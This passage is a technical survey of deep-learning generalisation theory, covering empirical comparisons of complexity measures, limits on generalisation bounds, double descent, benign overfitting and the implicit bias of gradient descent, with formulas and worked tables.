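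### Ten thousand networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) carried out the first large comparison of generalisation measures, covering more than 40, in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They chose three values each for batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width, and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They repeated the experiment five times and ran it once on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, for a total of more than 10,000 networks.

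The researchers stopped training each network when its training loss reached about 0.01. With a fixed number of epochs, some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the difference in generalisation. They left out data augmentation because networks trained with it often could not reach the target loss.

To score a measure, they compared networks in pairs. If μ and μ′ are the complexities of two networks, and g and g′ their generalisation gaps, Kendall's rank correlation is

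τ = average over pairs of sign(μ − μ′) × sign(g − g′)

τ is 1 if the more complex network always has the larger generalisation gap, −1 if it always has the smaller one, and 0 if complexity and the gap are unrelated. A τ of 0.4 means that the measure ranks 70 percent of pairs correctly.

A measure can get a high τ by tracking a single setting. In these experiments, a measure that ranked networks perfectly by depth and otherwise at random would get a τ of 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculated τ within small groups of networks that differed in only one setting. They averaged the results for each setting, then averaged over the seven settings to get a corrected score, Ψ. The depth-only measure gets a Ψ of 0.11.

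| Measure | τ, all pairs | Ψ | Only dropout varies | Only depth varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral complexity | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.762 | −0.908 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.263 | −0.341 | −0.833 | 0.526 |
| VC dimension bound | −0.251 | −0.154 | 0 | −0.909 |
| Length of the weight vector | 0.073 | 0.052 | −0.516 | 0.330 |
| Fisher–Rao norm | 0.078 | 0.154 | 0.147 | −0.553 |
| Variance of the gradients at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.119 | 0.141 |
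| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.270 | 0.934 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 | −0.076 | 0.546 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.148 | 0.824 |
| True gap plus random noise | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.657 | 0.717 |

The last row is a benchmark made by adding random errors of about 2 percentage points to the true gap. Relative sharpness, the most successful measure, depends on the smallest worst-case change in the weights, relative to their size, that raises the training error to 10 percent. It scored slightly higher than the benchmark on Ψ, but not on τ.

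Spectral complexity ranked networks in the wrong order more often than not. Deeper networks generalised better in this experiment, but they also have more spectral norms to multiply together. Dropout usually narrowed the generalisation gap but made the weights larger, which made most of the norms worse predictors of the gap.

These rankings hold for fairly small convolutional networks trained without data augmentation. Mason-Williams and colleagues later found that augmentation made networks both sharper and more accurate.

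### The worst case instead of the average

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues objected in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that an average can hide complete failures. They argued that a theory that explains generalisation should work for every change of setting within its scope. They trained networks of different widths and depths on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with different learning rates and training-set sizes, and tested 24 measures.

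Each test compared two combinations of settings that differed in one respect, such as a depth of two or three layers. Ten random seeds for each combination gave 100 pairs of networks per test. The sign-error is the share of pairs that the measure ranks wrongly, with more weight on pairs whose generalisation gaps differ more. Dziugaite and colleagues discarded differences too small to distinguish from noise, then took the highest sign-error over all the tests, which they call the robust sign-error. If a measure is always right in 99 tests and always wrong in one, its average sign-error is 0.01 but its robust sign-error is 1.

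Every one of the 24 measures had a robust sign-error of 1, so each had at least one test in which it ranked every pair wrongly. One failure among so many tests is a harsh standard, and Dziugaite and colleagues used it mainly to find out where measures break down:

- **Training-set size.** Most measures correctly fell as the training set grew. Some norm-based bounds rose instead, mostly in shallow, narrow networks. Nagarajan and Kolter had found the same problem in their own experiments.
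- **Depth.** Many measures failed in most tests. A flatness measure from PAC-Bayes theory did well when depth changed from three layers to four, but failed completely from four to five. Nearly all its failures were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted heavily.
- **Width.** Only 328 of the 4,000 tests remained after the removal of noise, because width hardly changed the gap in such overparameterised networks. Every measure had a robust sign-error close to 1 in the remaining tests.
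- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did better than the others.

In both studies, path norm and flatness do fairly well on average and spectral measures do badly. The results for depth differ. On CIFAR-10, Dziugaite and colleagues found no measure that predicted the effect of depth much better than a coin toss, while Jiang and colleagues found several. The networks also differed, as most in the earlier study used dropout and none in the later one did. The *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020), which describes a contest to find better measures, likewise reports that many measures work on only one dataset or for only one type of change.

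### Correlation and cause

A setting such as the learning rate may improve generalisation by lowering a complexity measure. It may also affect the two separately, in which case the measure predicts generalisation without causing it. Jiang and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart by calculating how much information a measure adds about which of two networks has the larger generalisation gap, given up to two of their settings. Relative sharpness again scored highest. Spectral complexity also scored fairly high, because this test ignores whether a correlation is positive or negative, but most of its information came from the networks' depth.

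The test assumes that settings affect generalisation only through some complexity measure. It also accounts for at most two of the seven settings at a time, so the other settings may still produce a correlation. Jiang and colleagues call their corrected score only a small step towards identifying causes.

Changing the measure directly would give better evidence, but its value results from training, so researchers can't simply set it. They can add the measure to the loss as a penalty. If generalisation doesn't improve, that is only weak evidence against the measure, because the penalty may have made training harder or ordinary training may already have kept the measure low.

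Dziugaite and colleagues use a linear classifier, the support vector machine, to show how a valid bound on test error can depend on a quantity that doesn't cause generalisation. The method picks the shortest weight vector w that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The test error is then at most roughly ρ‖w‖/m, where ρ is the length of the longest input and m is the number of examples. But multiplying w by ten makes this expression ten times as large without changing any prediction. The norm is informative only because the training method chose the shortest w, whose length reflects how far apart the two classes are in the data.

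A measure can be useful even if it does not cause good generalisation. Naganuma and colleagues used Takeuchi's criterion to decide which training runs to stop early during a hyperparameter search, and they discarded fewer promising runs than with the usual method, which relies on validation loss.

### Why no such bound can be tight everywhere

Even the best formula would fail in some cases. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) considered every possible rule that estimates test error from only the training sample and the learned function. They think this includes bounds based on VC dimension, norms or sharpness, and some compression bounds, but they acknowledge that other researchers may disagree.

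Suppose that a network can produce every labelling of 100,000 images, and that it has fitted a random sample of 50,000 perfectly. Let h be the function it has learned. Two different situations could have produced this result:

- The true labels are exactly those that h gives, and the training algorithm always returns h if it fits the sample. The test error over the 100,000 images is zero.
- The true labels are random, and the algorithm picked h at random from all the functions that fit the sample. About half of its answers on the other 50,000 images are wrong, so the test error is about 25 percent.

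The sample and the function are the same in both situations, so the rule must give the same estimate. In one of them, that estimate is wrong by at least about 12.5 percentage points. In general, if the VC dimension is d and the sample has m ≤ d/2 examples, the error of the estimate is at least about

(d − m) / 4d ≥ 1/8

For any rule, errors this large occur at least about half the time in one of the two situations.

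A rule that also uses the training algorithm can do better, but not for every algorithm. Gastpar and colleagues illustrate this with parity functions, which compute whether a chosen set of input bits contains an odd number of ones. Any two parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learned one is either perfect or no better than guessing. If there are fewer examples than input bits, several parity functions fit the sample. An algorithm biased towards some of them succeeds when the true function is one of those, but it may be impossible to tell from the sample whether it is. For a natural family of such algorithms, any estimate of test error is wrong by at least 25 percentage points with at least 14 percent probability.

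The theorem doesn't show that a bound is loose for any particular network and dataset. Compression bounds can be informative for photographs, for example, because networks that compress well can fit the labels. The same bounds are loose when the true function has no short description, even if the algorithm finds it. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a bound specify the distributions on which it is tight or make suitable assumptions about the training algorithm. The theorem covers only rules that use the training sample alone, so it doesn't rule out measuring test error on held-out data.

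### Small changes in training

Rankings show only whether a measure moves in the right direction. Zhang and Louis, in a 2025 paper revised in 2026, also examined how far measures move when test error barely changes. One of their main examples is the path norm, which combines the products of the weights along every path through a network. They trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, on 100 to 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

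| Optimiser | Learning rate | Path norm with few images | As the training set grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.01 | About 100,000 | Fell steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | About 0.1 | Both rose and fell |
| Adam | 0.001 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | Fell by a factor of about 10,000 |

Adam, a common alternative to plain gradient descent, adapts the size of each weight's updates. Test error was similar in all three cases.

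The path norm was no more reliable when Zhang and Louis replaced a growing share of the labels with wrong ones. With momentum, it fell as the share of wrong labels grew if the learning rate was 0.001, but rose if the rate was 0.1. It also kept changing after the networks had fitted every training image, rising with Adam and slowly falling with momentum. This is probably because a network can keep reducing its training loss by enlarging its output scores without changing its predicted classes.

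Two networks can have similar test errors without computing the same function, so some of these changes could be legitimate. Zhang and Louis therefore constructed a case in which the function provably stays the same. In a network with suitable normalisation layers, multiplying all the trained weights by a constant doesn't change the output. They proved that training such a network with an exponentially growing learning rate and a matching weight decay schedule produces the same function at every step as training with fixed values of both, but with far larger weights. In experiments on MNIST, the path norm and several PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude while test error stayed almost flat. The raw size of the weights therefore cannot be a cause of test error in these networks.

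To compare measures, Zhang and Louis looked at pairs of networks whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point. For each measure C, they calculated

instability = median of |ln C − ln C′|

over these pairs, then took the median over six combinations of architecture and dataset. Raising e to this power gives the factor by which the measure typically differs between two equally accurate networks.

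| Measure | Instability | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0 | 1 |
| PAC-Bayes, relative to weight size | 0.084 | 1.1 |
| Inverse margin | 0.207 | 1.2 |
| PAC-Bayes, standard version | 0.516 | 1.7 |
| Path norm | 1.073 | 2.9 |
| Distance from initialisation | 1.405 | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | 65.467 | About 10²⁸ |

The product of spectral norms is so unstable partly because small differences multiply across many layers. In the shallowest architecture, trained on CIFAR-10, the factor was only about 38. Zhang and Louis point out that stability alone is not enough, since the number of parameters is perfectly stable but predicts generalisation poorly.

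Some researchers would reply that the optimiser influences which function a network learns, so a good measure should respond to it. Zhang and Louis agree, and object only to measures that change greatly when predictions and test error do not.

### Measures that miss the difficulty of the data

The standard PAC-Bayes measure is less sensitive to training settings than the path norm, but it has a different weakness. For m training examples and weights w, it is

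√[ (‖w‖²/4σ² + ln(m/δ) + 10) / m ]

where σ is the amount of random noise that the weights tolerate before training error rises noticeably. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 with the same settings on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Test error was lowest on MNIST and fell fastest there as the training set grew, while on CIFAR-10 it was highest and fell most slowly. The PAC-Bayes measure gave nearly the same curve for all three.

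Zhang and Louis criticise the 2022 compression method of Lotfi and colleagues, which guaranteed at most 16.6 percent error on CIFAR-10. They found that the compressed network's training error, which enters the bound, was large and rose with the size of the training set, approaching its test error, while the KL divergence hardly changed. They think the bound is tight mainly because compression introduces many training errors, so it reveals more about the compression than about why the original network generalises. The bound is still a valid guarantee for the compressed network, and they object only to its use as an explanation.

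### The marginal-likelihood bound

Zhang and Louis compare these measures with a PAC-Bayes bound that Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Louis published in 2020. It does not use the trained weights at all. Let P(S) be the probability that a network with random weights classifies every example in the training set S correctly. This is the marginal likelihood of the labels. The posterior Q is the prior restricted to functions that fit the data, so every function in it has Q(h) = P(h)/P(S), and the KL divergence is

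KL(Q‖P) = ln( 1/P(S) )

For yes-or-no labels, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set and at least 1 − γ over the choice of h from Q, the test error ε satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) < [ ln(1/P(S)) + ln m + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ) ] / (m − 1)

Suppose there are 10,000 examples, δ and γ are both 0.05, and P(S) is e^(−1,000). The bound then guarantees a test error below 9.7 percent, even though P(S) is tiny. There are 2^10,000 possible labellings, so the average labelling has a probability of 2^(−10,000). With random labels, P(S) is therefore unlikely to be much larger than that, and at that value the bound is about 50 percent, the same as guessing.

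In tests with two-class versions of the three datasets, the bound was close to the actual test error. It ranked the datasets in the right order and reproduced the different rates at which error fell with more data. It also rose smoothly as Zhang and Louis corrupted more of the labels.

They then rearranged the pixels of MNIST images. Applying the same rearrangement to every image makes no difference to a fully connected network, because its structure doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours. Test error stayed at about 3 percent and the bound at 14.2 percent. When the training and test images had separate random rearrangements, test error rose to about 50 percent and the bound to 53.2 percent. For ResNet-50, whose convolutions rely on neighbouring pixels, even a shared rearrangement raised test error from about 2 to about 5 percent and the bound from 10.1 to 17.0 percent.

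The bound is stable partly because it depends only on the architecture and the data. It gives the same value whichever optimiser trained the network, so it cannot rank different solutions correctly, which Neyshabur and colleagues require a measure to do. The guarantee also applies to a function drawn at random from Q, which may differ from the function that training finds.

Zhang and Louis estimate P(S) by treating the network as a Gaussian process, the limit of an infinitely wide network. This approximation predicts the behaviour of real networks well on the datasets they used, but it leaves out feature learning, in which training changes how the network represents its inputs. The bound therefore cannot explain why some networks of ordinary width do better than their infinitely wide counterparts.

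## Double descent and harmless interpolation

Double descent is a pattern in which test error falls as a model grows, rises to a peak near the point where the model can just fit every training example, and then falls again. The U-shaped curve of the bias–variance trade-off lacks this second fall. Linear regression is the simplest model that shows the pattern, and its error has an exact formula.

### The peak in linear regression

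Suppose each input x has p features, drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. Its label is y = β·x + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero and variance σ². A learner estimates the coefficients β from n examples. The excess error of an estimate β̂ is its expected squared error on fresh data minus the unavoidable σ², and it equals ‖β̂ − β‖².

If p is less than n, least squares has one solution. If p is greater than n, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the training data exactly. The usual choice is the shortest one, the minimum-norm solution, which gradient descent also finds if it starts from zero. If X is the matrix with one row per training input, this solution is

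β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

Substituting y = Xβ + ε gives

β̂ − β = −(I − Π)β + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε, where Π = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X

The matrix Π projects onto the space that the training inputs span. The first term is the part of β outside that space, about which the data contain no information. The second term comes from fitting the noise and lies inside the space. The two are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up. The training inputs span n of the p dimensions in random directions, so on average they capture a share n/p of ‖β‖². Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the exact result:

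excess error = σ²p/(n − p − 1) if p ≤ n − 2

excess error = ‖β‖²(1 − n/p) + σ²n/(p − n − 1) if p ≥ n + 2

Between these two ranges, the expected error is infinite. With 100 examples, a noise variance of 1 and ‖β‖² = 5, the formulas give the following values. The last column is for ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients.

| Features p | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error | Excess error, best ridge penalty |
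|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 90 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.6 |
| 110 | 0.5 | 11.1 | 11.6 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

A single training example is enough to explain the peak. With one feature, the estimate is y/x = β + ε/x, so if x is 0.01, the noise in the estimate is 100 times as large as the noise in the label. With many features, the minimum-norm solution divides the noise by the length of the whole input vector, which is rarely that small. When there are many examples, the noise is amplified most in the direction in which the training inputs vary least. If the number of features p is close to the number of examples n, the inputs hardly vary in that direction, and fitting the noise along it takes very large coefficients. With many more features than examples, the inputs vary substantially in every direction they span, so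 the coefficients stay small.

In this example, the error in the second descent stays above the lowest error before the peak. The model's features carry the whole signal, however few there are, so small models have no bias. Past the peak, the variance falls, but the bias rises towards 5, the error of always predicting zero. The lowest excess error beyond the peak is about 3.5, near p = 183, and every model with 76 features or fewer has a lower excess error than that.

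### Removing the peak

Ridge regression minimises the sum of squared errors plus λ‖β̂‖². In this example, the best λ is pσ²/‖β‖², or 20 when p = 100. The penalty prevents the huge coefficients, so the peak disappears. At p = 100, where the minimum-norm solution has infinite expected error, the best ridge solution has an excess error of about 1.8. (The ridge figures are approximations for large samples.)

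In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) proved that the best ridge penalty always beats the minimum-norm solution when all features are equally strong and independent. They also showed that a learner can find an equally good penalty in large samples without knowing the signal or the noise in advance, by using leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests each example on a model fitted to the others. The peak therefore comes from fitting the noise exactly with barely enough parameters, and a well-tuned penalty avoids it at any model size.

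### When the larger model wins

Test error can be lowest in the second descent when small models leave out part of the signal. In another example from Belkin and colleagues, 100 features affect the label, and the model uses p of them, chosen at random. There are 40 training examples, ‖β‖² is 1 and the noise variance is 0.04. Among models with fewer features than examples, the one with no features has the lowest test error, 1.04. The model with all 100 features has a test error of 0.67.

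The result changes if the modeller knows which features matter most and adds those first. If the squared coefficients fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the best model has about 14 features and a test error of 0.12. Large interpolating models therefore have an advantage when there are many useful features, each one is weak, and nobody knows which to choose.

Hastie and colleagues describe a case closer to neural networks, in which the label depends on a few hidden factors and each feature is a noisy measurement of those factors. Adding features averages out the measurement noise, so the test error keeps falling past the peak and is lowest when there are far more features than training examples. With that many features, the best ridge penalty shrinks to zero, so interpolating the data is as good as any ridge fit.

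### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

In 2020, Peter Bartlett, Philip Long and colleagues identified the conditions under which minimum-norm regression can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as possible. The signal must lie in a few directions in which the inputs vary strongly, and the inputs must also vary weakly in very many other directions.

Suppose there are 100 examples and the noise variance is 1. Five directions have variance 1 and carry the whole signal, with ‖β‖² = 5 again. Another 10,000 directions have variance 0.0001 and carry none of it. The minimum-norm solution fits the signal with the strong directions, because a weak direction would need a much larger coefficient to have the same effect. It fits the remaining noise with a small contribution from each weak direction. On a new input, these contributions mostly cancel and add only about 0.01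 to the squared error. Errors in the five strong coefficients add about 0.05. The excess error is therefore about 0.06, although the model reproduces all 100 noisy labels.

In general, let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs in their principal directions, and let k be the number of strong ones. Up to a constant factor, the noise adds at most

σ²(k/n + n/R_k), where R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …)

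R_k is the effective number of weak directions, which is 10,000 in the example. Here k is the smallest number for which the remaining variances add up to at least a constant times n times the largest of them. The sum of the weak variances must also be small compared with n times the strong ones, or the weak directions will absorb part of the signal. In the earlier example with 1,000 equally strong features, the noise did little harm, but the model lost 90 percent of the signal because no direction had more variance than the others.

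Bartlett and his colleagues called this benign overfitting. The name is slightly misleading, because the model interpolates the noise without the rise in test error that usually defines overfitting. Lavie and colleagues distinguish three outcomes for a model that interpolates noisy data:

- **Benign:** the predictions are right almost everywhere. As the sample grows, the test error approaches the noise level σ².
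- **Tempered:** the predictions are roughly right, but fitting the noise clearly hurts. Predicting the label of the nearest training example is a simple case. It copies the noise in that label, so its error approaches 2σ².
- **Catastrophic:** the predictions are wrong nearly everywhere, as at the peak of double descent.

The degree-9 polynomial from the first section, with its ten coefficients for ten points, was exactly at the peak. Lavie and colleagues show what can happen beyond it by fitting noisy data with Legendre polynomials, a standard family with one polynomial of each degree. The high-degree polynomials are smaller on average between −1 and 1. The degree-10 polynomial needs a coefficient about 4.6 times as large as the constant's to match its average size, so the minimum-norm solution is biased towards low degrees. Test error depended heavily on the number of coefficients when there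 were fewer coefficients than examples, but hardly at all when there were many more. The strength of the bias towards low degrees affected only the larger models, and a wide range of strengths worked well.

### Double descent in neural networks

Mikhail Belkin, Daniel Hsu, Siyuan Ma and Soumik Mandal named double descent in 2019 and showed it in random-feature regression, decision trees, boosting and neural networks with one hidden layer. According to *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020), Manfred Opper and colleagues had already analysed the pattern in theory, and Robert Duin had found very similar curves on real data. Many of the early curves showed error against the number of examples instead of the number of features.

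Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues extended the experiments to modern deep networks in *Deep Double Descent* (2019). The number of parameters does not tell us when a deep network can fit its training data, so they defined effective model complexity (EMC) for a whole training procedure:

EMC = max { n : average training error on n examples ≤ ε }

where ε is a small tolerance. The procedure includes the architecture, the optimiser and the number of epochs, and the result also depends on the source of the data and the labels. In the linear example, the EMC is simply p. Nakkiran and colleagues proposed that raising the EMC lowers test error when the EMC is well below or well above the number of training examples, but may raise it when the two are close. They acknowledged that this is informal, because it doesn't specify ε or how close is close. Allerbo and Schön add that the EMC is often impossible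 to calculate in practice.

The hypothesis predicts a peak along three different axes:

- **Model-wise:** a wider network can fit more examples, so test error peaks at the width where the network just fits the training set.
- **Epoch-wise:** longer training also lets a network fit more examples. The test error of a large network can therefore fall, rise and fall again during a single training run.
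- **Sample-wise:** adding data moves the peak towards larger models, so a model that was safely past it may end up on it.

Under the linear formula, more data can increase the error. With 100 features, the excess error is 3.5 for 50 examples, 10.5 for 90, 11.1 for 110 and 1.0 for 200. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same effect in translation transformers, some of which did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000. Morris and colleagues found that double descent in language models begins when the dataset exceeds the model's storage capacity.

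Nakkiran and colleagues also found that wrong labels make the peak higher. This agrees with the linear formula, where the variance is proportional to σ². If σ² is zero and the model includes every relevant feature, the peak vanishes. But signal from missing features acts as extra noise, which may be why Nakkiran and colleagues also found a peak on CIFAR-100 without adding any wrong labels.

### Newer experiments

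Whether the second descent leads to a better model depends on the task. In *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data*, Vigl and Heinrich (2025) trained transformers on 40,000 simulated jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, to predict each jet's momentum at right angles to the beam. Test error showed double descent both as the networks became wider and as training continued for up to 4,000 epochs, but it did not fall below its first minimum in either case.

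Larger networks did perform better in another task, where the researchers classified collision events and kept the version of each network from its best epoch. With 3,000 training events, the peak disappeared and test error fell steadily as networks grew. With 150,000 events and a deeper network, the peak remained, but the largest networks, with up to a billion parameters, clearly outperformed the small ones. Vigl and Heinrich chose the best epoch using the test set, so their reported errors are somewhat optimistic. Without early stopping, large networks did no better than small ones in this task either.

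Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, studied how networks learn wrong labels by changing 30 percent of the labels in CIFAR-10 and training fully connected networks with two, four and six hidden layers. For the first 100 epochs, the largest network learned only the correctly labelled images. It then learned the wrong labels, and its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000. After that, the test loss fell again, although the network still fitted the wrong labels.

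The two smaller networks showed no second descent, even after ten times as many epochs. By the end, all three fitted the correct and wrong labels about equally well, so a good fit to both is not enough to make interpolation harmless. In the later layers of the largest network, activations for mislabelled images separated from those for correctly labelled images of the same class. Kubo and colleagues suggest that this separation lets a network fit wrong labels without affecting its other predictions. But the four-layer network separated them about as well and had no second descent, so separation alone cannot explain the second descent.

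Anyone who fine-tunes a model with a LoRA adapter has to choose the adapter's rank r, which sets how many parameters it adds to each layer. In *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity*, Ma (2026) fine-tuned DeiT-Tiny, a small pretrained image transformer, on 5,000 CIFAR-100 images with 20 percent wrong labels. For comparison, Ma also trained all the weights of the same layers directly.

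| Rank | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | Lowest test loss, 0.40 nats below direct training, with 0.7 percent as many weights |
| 16–24 | Training accuracy passed 99 percent |
| 64 | Highest test loss, 0.53 nats above rank 1 |
| 144 | The adapter had as many weights as direct training |
| 192 | The adapter could express any change to the layers, but test loss was only 0.03 nats below the peak |
| 576 | Test loss first matched direct training to within 0.05 nats, with four times as many weights |

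The second descent was real but had little practical use, because no rank beyond the peak both saved parameters and matched direct training. The number of parameters also didn't predict the peak, since the new output layer alone had 19,300 trainable parameters, almost four times the number of examples. When Ma trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on the same images, the second descent went well below the first minimum. The advantage of small adapters therefore doesn't come from the images or the noise alone. Pretraining already supplies useful features, so a tiny change may be enough to learn the task but too small to memorise the wrong labels.

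### Two kinds of parameter

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that the classic double descent curves outside deep learning combine two ways of adding parameters. In the 2019 experiment with decision trees, for example, Belkin and his co-authors first let a single tree grow more leaves. Once the tree could grow no further, they averaged more and more full-sized trees. Test error rose as the single tree approached its full size and fell as they added trees. Curth and colleagues repeated the experiment but varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. Adding leaves gave a U-shaped or steadily falling error curve, and adding trees never raised the error. By switching from leaves to trees earlier, they could move the peak or remove it.

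Minimum-norm linear regression has a second, less obvious kind of parameter when the number of features, p, exceeds the number of training examples, n. It is then equivalent to building n new features from the p original ones, without using the labels, and fitting a coefficient to each. Adding original features improves the new ones but doesn't increase the number of coefficients to fit. Curth and colleagues separated the two steps by fitting fewer than n coefficients to the new features. They could then choose where the peak in test error appeared, produce several peaks, or get a second descent in models that never interpolated.

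They also proposed a measure of complexity under which the second descent disappears. All these models predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, ŷ(x) = s₁(x)y₁ + … + sₙ(x)yₙ. The effective number of parameters is

p_eff = n × average of [ s₁(x)² + … + sₙ(x)² ]

When computed over the training inputs, p_eff equals the generalised degrees of freedom for least squares with p < n, where both are p, and for interpolating linear models, where both are n. But p_eff can keep changing after interpolation if it is computed over fresh inputs.

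In the Gaussian example, p_eff for fresh inputs is n times the variance divided by σ². It is about 1,111 at p = 110, 122 at p = 183 and 11 at p = 1,000, and the corresponding excess errors are 11.6, 3.5 and 4.6. Excess error is U-shaped when plotted against p_eff. Curth and colleagues found that the curves for trees, boosting and random-feature regression also became U-shaped when plotted this way.

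The distinction between training inputs and fresh inputs may also explain why statisticians didn't notice double descent earlier. Classical theory often considered new labels at the training inputs. In that setting, an interpolating model's excess error is always σ², because the model repeats the noise in the old labels, so a second descent is impossible.

Allerbo and Schön object that p_eff is defined almost in terms of the generalisation error, which rules out double descent from the start. The Gaussian example partly supports this objection, because the variance is one of the two components of the excess error, so plotting error against p_eff partly plots error against itself. Their own measure, feature-similarity complexity, depends only on how similar the features of different inputs are. Random-feature regression and random forests still show double descent when complexity is measured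 this way.

Much of this dispute arises from the difference between expressive capacity and effective complexity. Adding random features lets the model express more functions, which raises the feature-similarity measure. But the minimum-norm rule then selects functions that are less sensitive to noise, and p_eff falls. Test error can therefore descend twice as capacity grows, yet form a U when plotted against a measure of the learned function.

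The evidence for neural networks is less clear. In the 2019 experiment, Belkin and his co-authors started each small network from the trained weights of the next smaller one, but started large networks from random weights. On MNIST, Allerbo and Schön found that the second descent began exactly at this switch, so it may be an artefact of the switch. On CIFAR-10, they started every network from random weights and still found double descent as the number of hidden units grew. The double descent disappeared when they plotted error against feature-similarity complexity, because the largest networks had lower complexity by this measure. Curth and colleagues did not test deep networks and leave open whether their explanation applies to them.

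### Soft inductive biases

Wilson argues that neither double descent nor harmless interpolation requires a new theory. He explains both by soft inductive biases, which favour some functions over others without excluding any. A hard bias restricts the model class. For example, a convolutional network applies the same filter at every position. A soft version would start with a fully connected network and penalise differences between weights that a convolutional network would share.

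Wilson's main example is a 150th-order version of the penalised polynomial from the first section. It describes both simple and complicated patterns reasonably well but can also fit pure noise exactly, the same behaviour that Zhang and colleagues found surprising in neural networks. He also describes a Gaussian process, a method biased towards smooth functions, that fitted CIFAR-10 exactly even when some labels were wrong. Its test accuracy fell gradually as the share of wrong labels rose, as it does in neural networks.

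Zhang and colleagues maintained in 2021 that there was not yet a precise formal measure by which these large networks are simple. Wilson replies that description length is such a measure. Generalisation bounds based on description length can also fall with test error during the second descent, because larger networks that fit the data equally well may compress better.

One explanation of double descent uses effective dimensionality, the number of directions in which the loss is strongly curved. This number rises with model size until the model can fit the training data. As the model grows further, flat solutions take up a growing share of all the solutions that fit, so training is more likely to find one. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, effective dimensionality and test loss fell together during the second descent.

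Curth and colleagues dispute this explanation for linear regression, where they say effective dimensionality does not fall once p exceeds n. They are right in the Gaussian example, where the loss has 100 curved directions whenever p exceeds 100. The curvatures grow with p, so effective dimensionality rises towards 100 while the variance falls. Wilson reports that it falls in another linear model, in which every feature is a noisy copy of the label. Effective dimensionality therefore doesn't explain the peak in general, but this does not affect the broader argument about soft preferences.

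Soft preferences also don't always replace hard constraints. Wilson cites earlier work in which models with a preference for rotational symmetry predicted the properties of molecules as well as models with the constraint built in. However, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that penalising errors on rotated molecules did not make their unconstrained network improve faster with more computation. Whether a soft preference is enough may depend on how it is introduced, as well as on scale.

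### What learned features leave open

The linear results assume fixed features, whereas a neural network learns its features during training. Hastie and colleagues note that the linear theory describes networks only when training hardly changes their weights, and that learning the features could change how an interpolating model behaves. Lavie and colleagues say that the linear results carry over almost unchanged to very wide networks of this kind. In other networks, the features adapt to the task, which can greatly reduce the number of training examples needed.

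Wilson agrees that feature learning, which he calls representation learning, largely distinguishes neural networks, though other methods can do it too. His example is estimating the angle at which a face is turned. Photographs of two people facing the same way may differ in almost every pixel. A network can learn features that make such photographs similar, and then use them to predict an angle far from those in its training data. A method that compares raw pixels would need many faces at nearby angles.

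Bartlett and his colleagues proved that a linear model can fit noise harmlessly if the signal lies in a few strong directions among its features, but they did not show why a network trained on photographs would learn features with that property. The concept of soft inductive bias describes a network's bias towards simpler functions without deriving it from the training process, and Wilson calls it an open question why this bias seems stronger in larger networks.

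## How training choices select simple or complex functions

An overparameterised network can fit its training data with many sets of weights, some of which predict new data far better than others. They all have the same training error, so which one training reaches depends on the starting weights, the algorithm and settings such as the learning rate. An algorithm's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others without any explicit penalty. We can derive this bias exactly for linear models.

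### Gradient descent and the shortest solution

Suppose a linear model has more coefficients than training examples, so that many coefficient vectors β fit the data. If X has one row per training input and the loss is ½‖Xβ − y‖², gradient descent with learning rate η repeats the step

β ← β − ηXᵀ(Xβ − y)

The proof that it finds the shortest solution takes four steps:

1. Multiplying Xᵀ by any vector gives a weighted sum of the training inputs. If β starts at zero, it therefore always remains a weighted sum of the training inputs.
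2. With a small enough learning rate, β converges to a solution β̂ that fits the data, so Xβ̂ = y.
3. If β′ is any other solution, then X(β′ − β̂) = 0. The difference β′ − β̂ is at right angles to every training input, and therefore to β̂ as well.
4. By Pythagoras, ‖β′‖² = ‖β̂‖² + ‖β′ − β̂‖², so β′ is longer than β̂.

For example, take the single equation 3β₁ + 4β₂ = 25. From (0, 0), gradient descent moves in the direction (3, 4) and stops at (3, 4), which has length 5. From (4, −3), it moves in the same direction but stops at (7, 1), which has length about 7.1. The starting point matters because training never changes the part of β that the data don't constrain.

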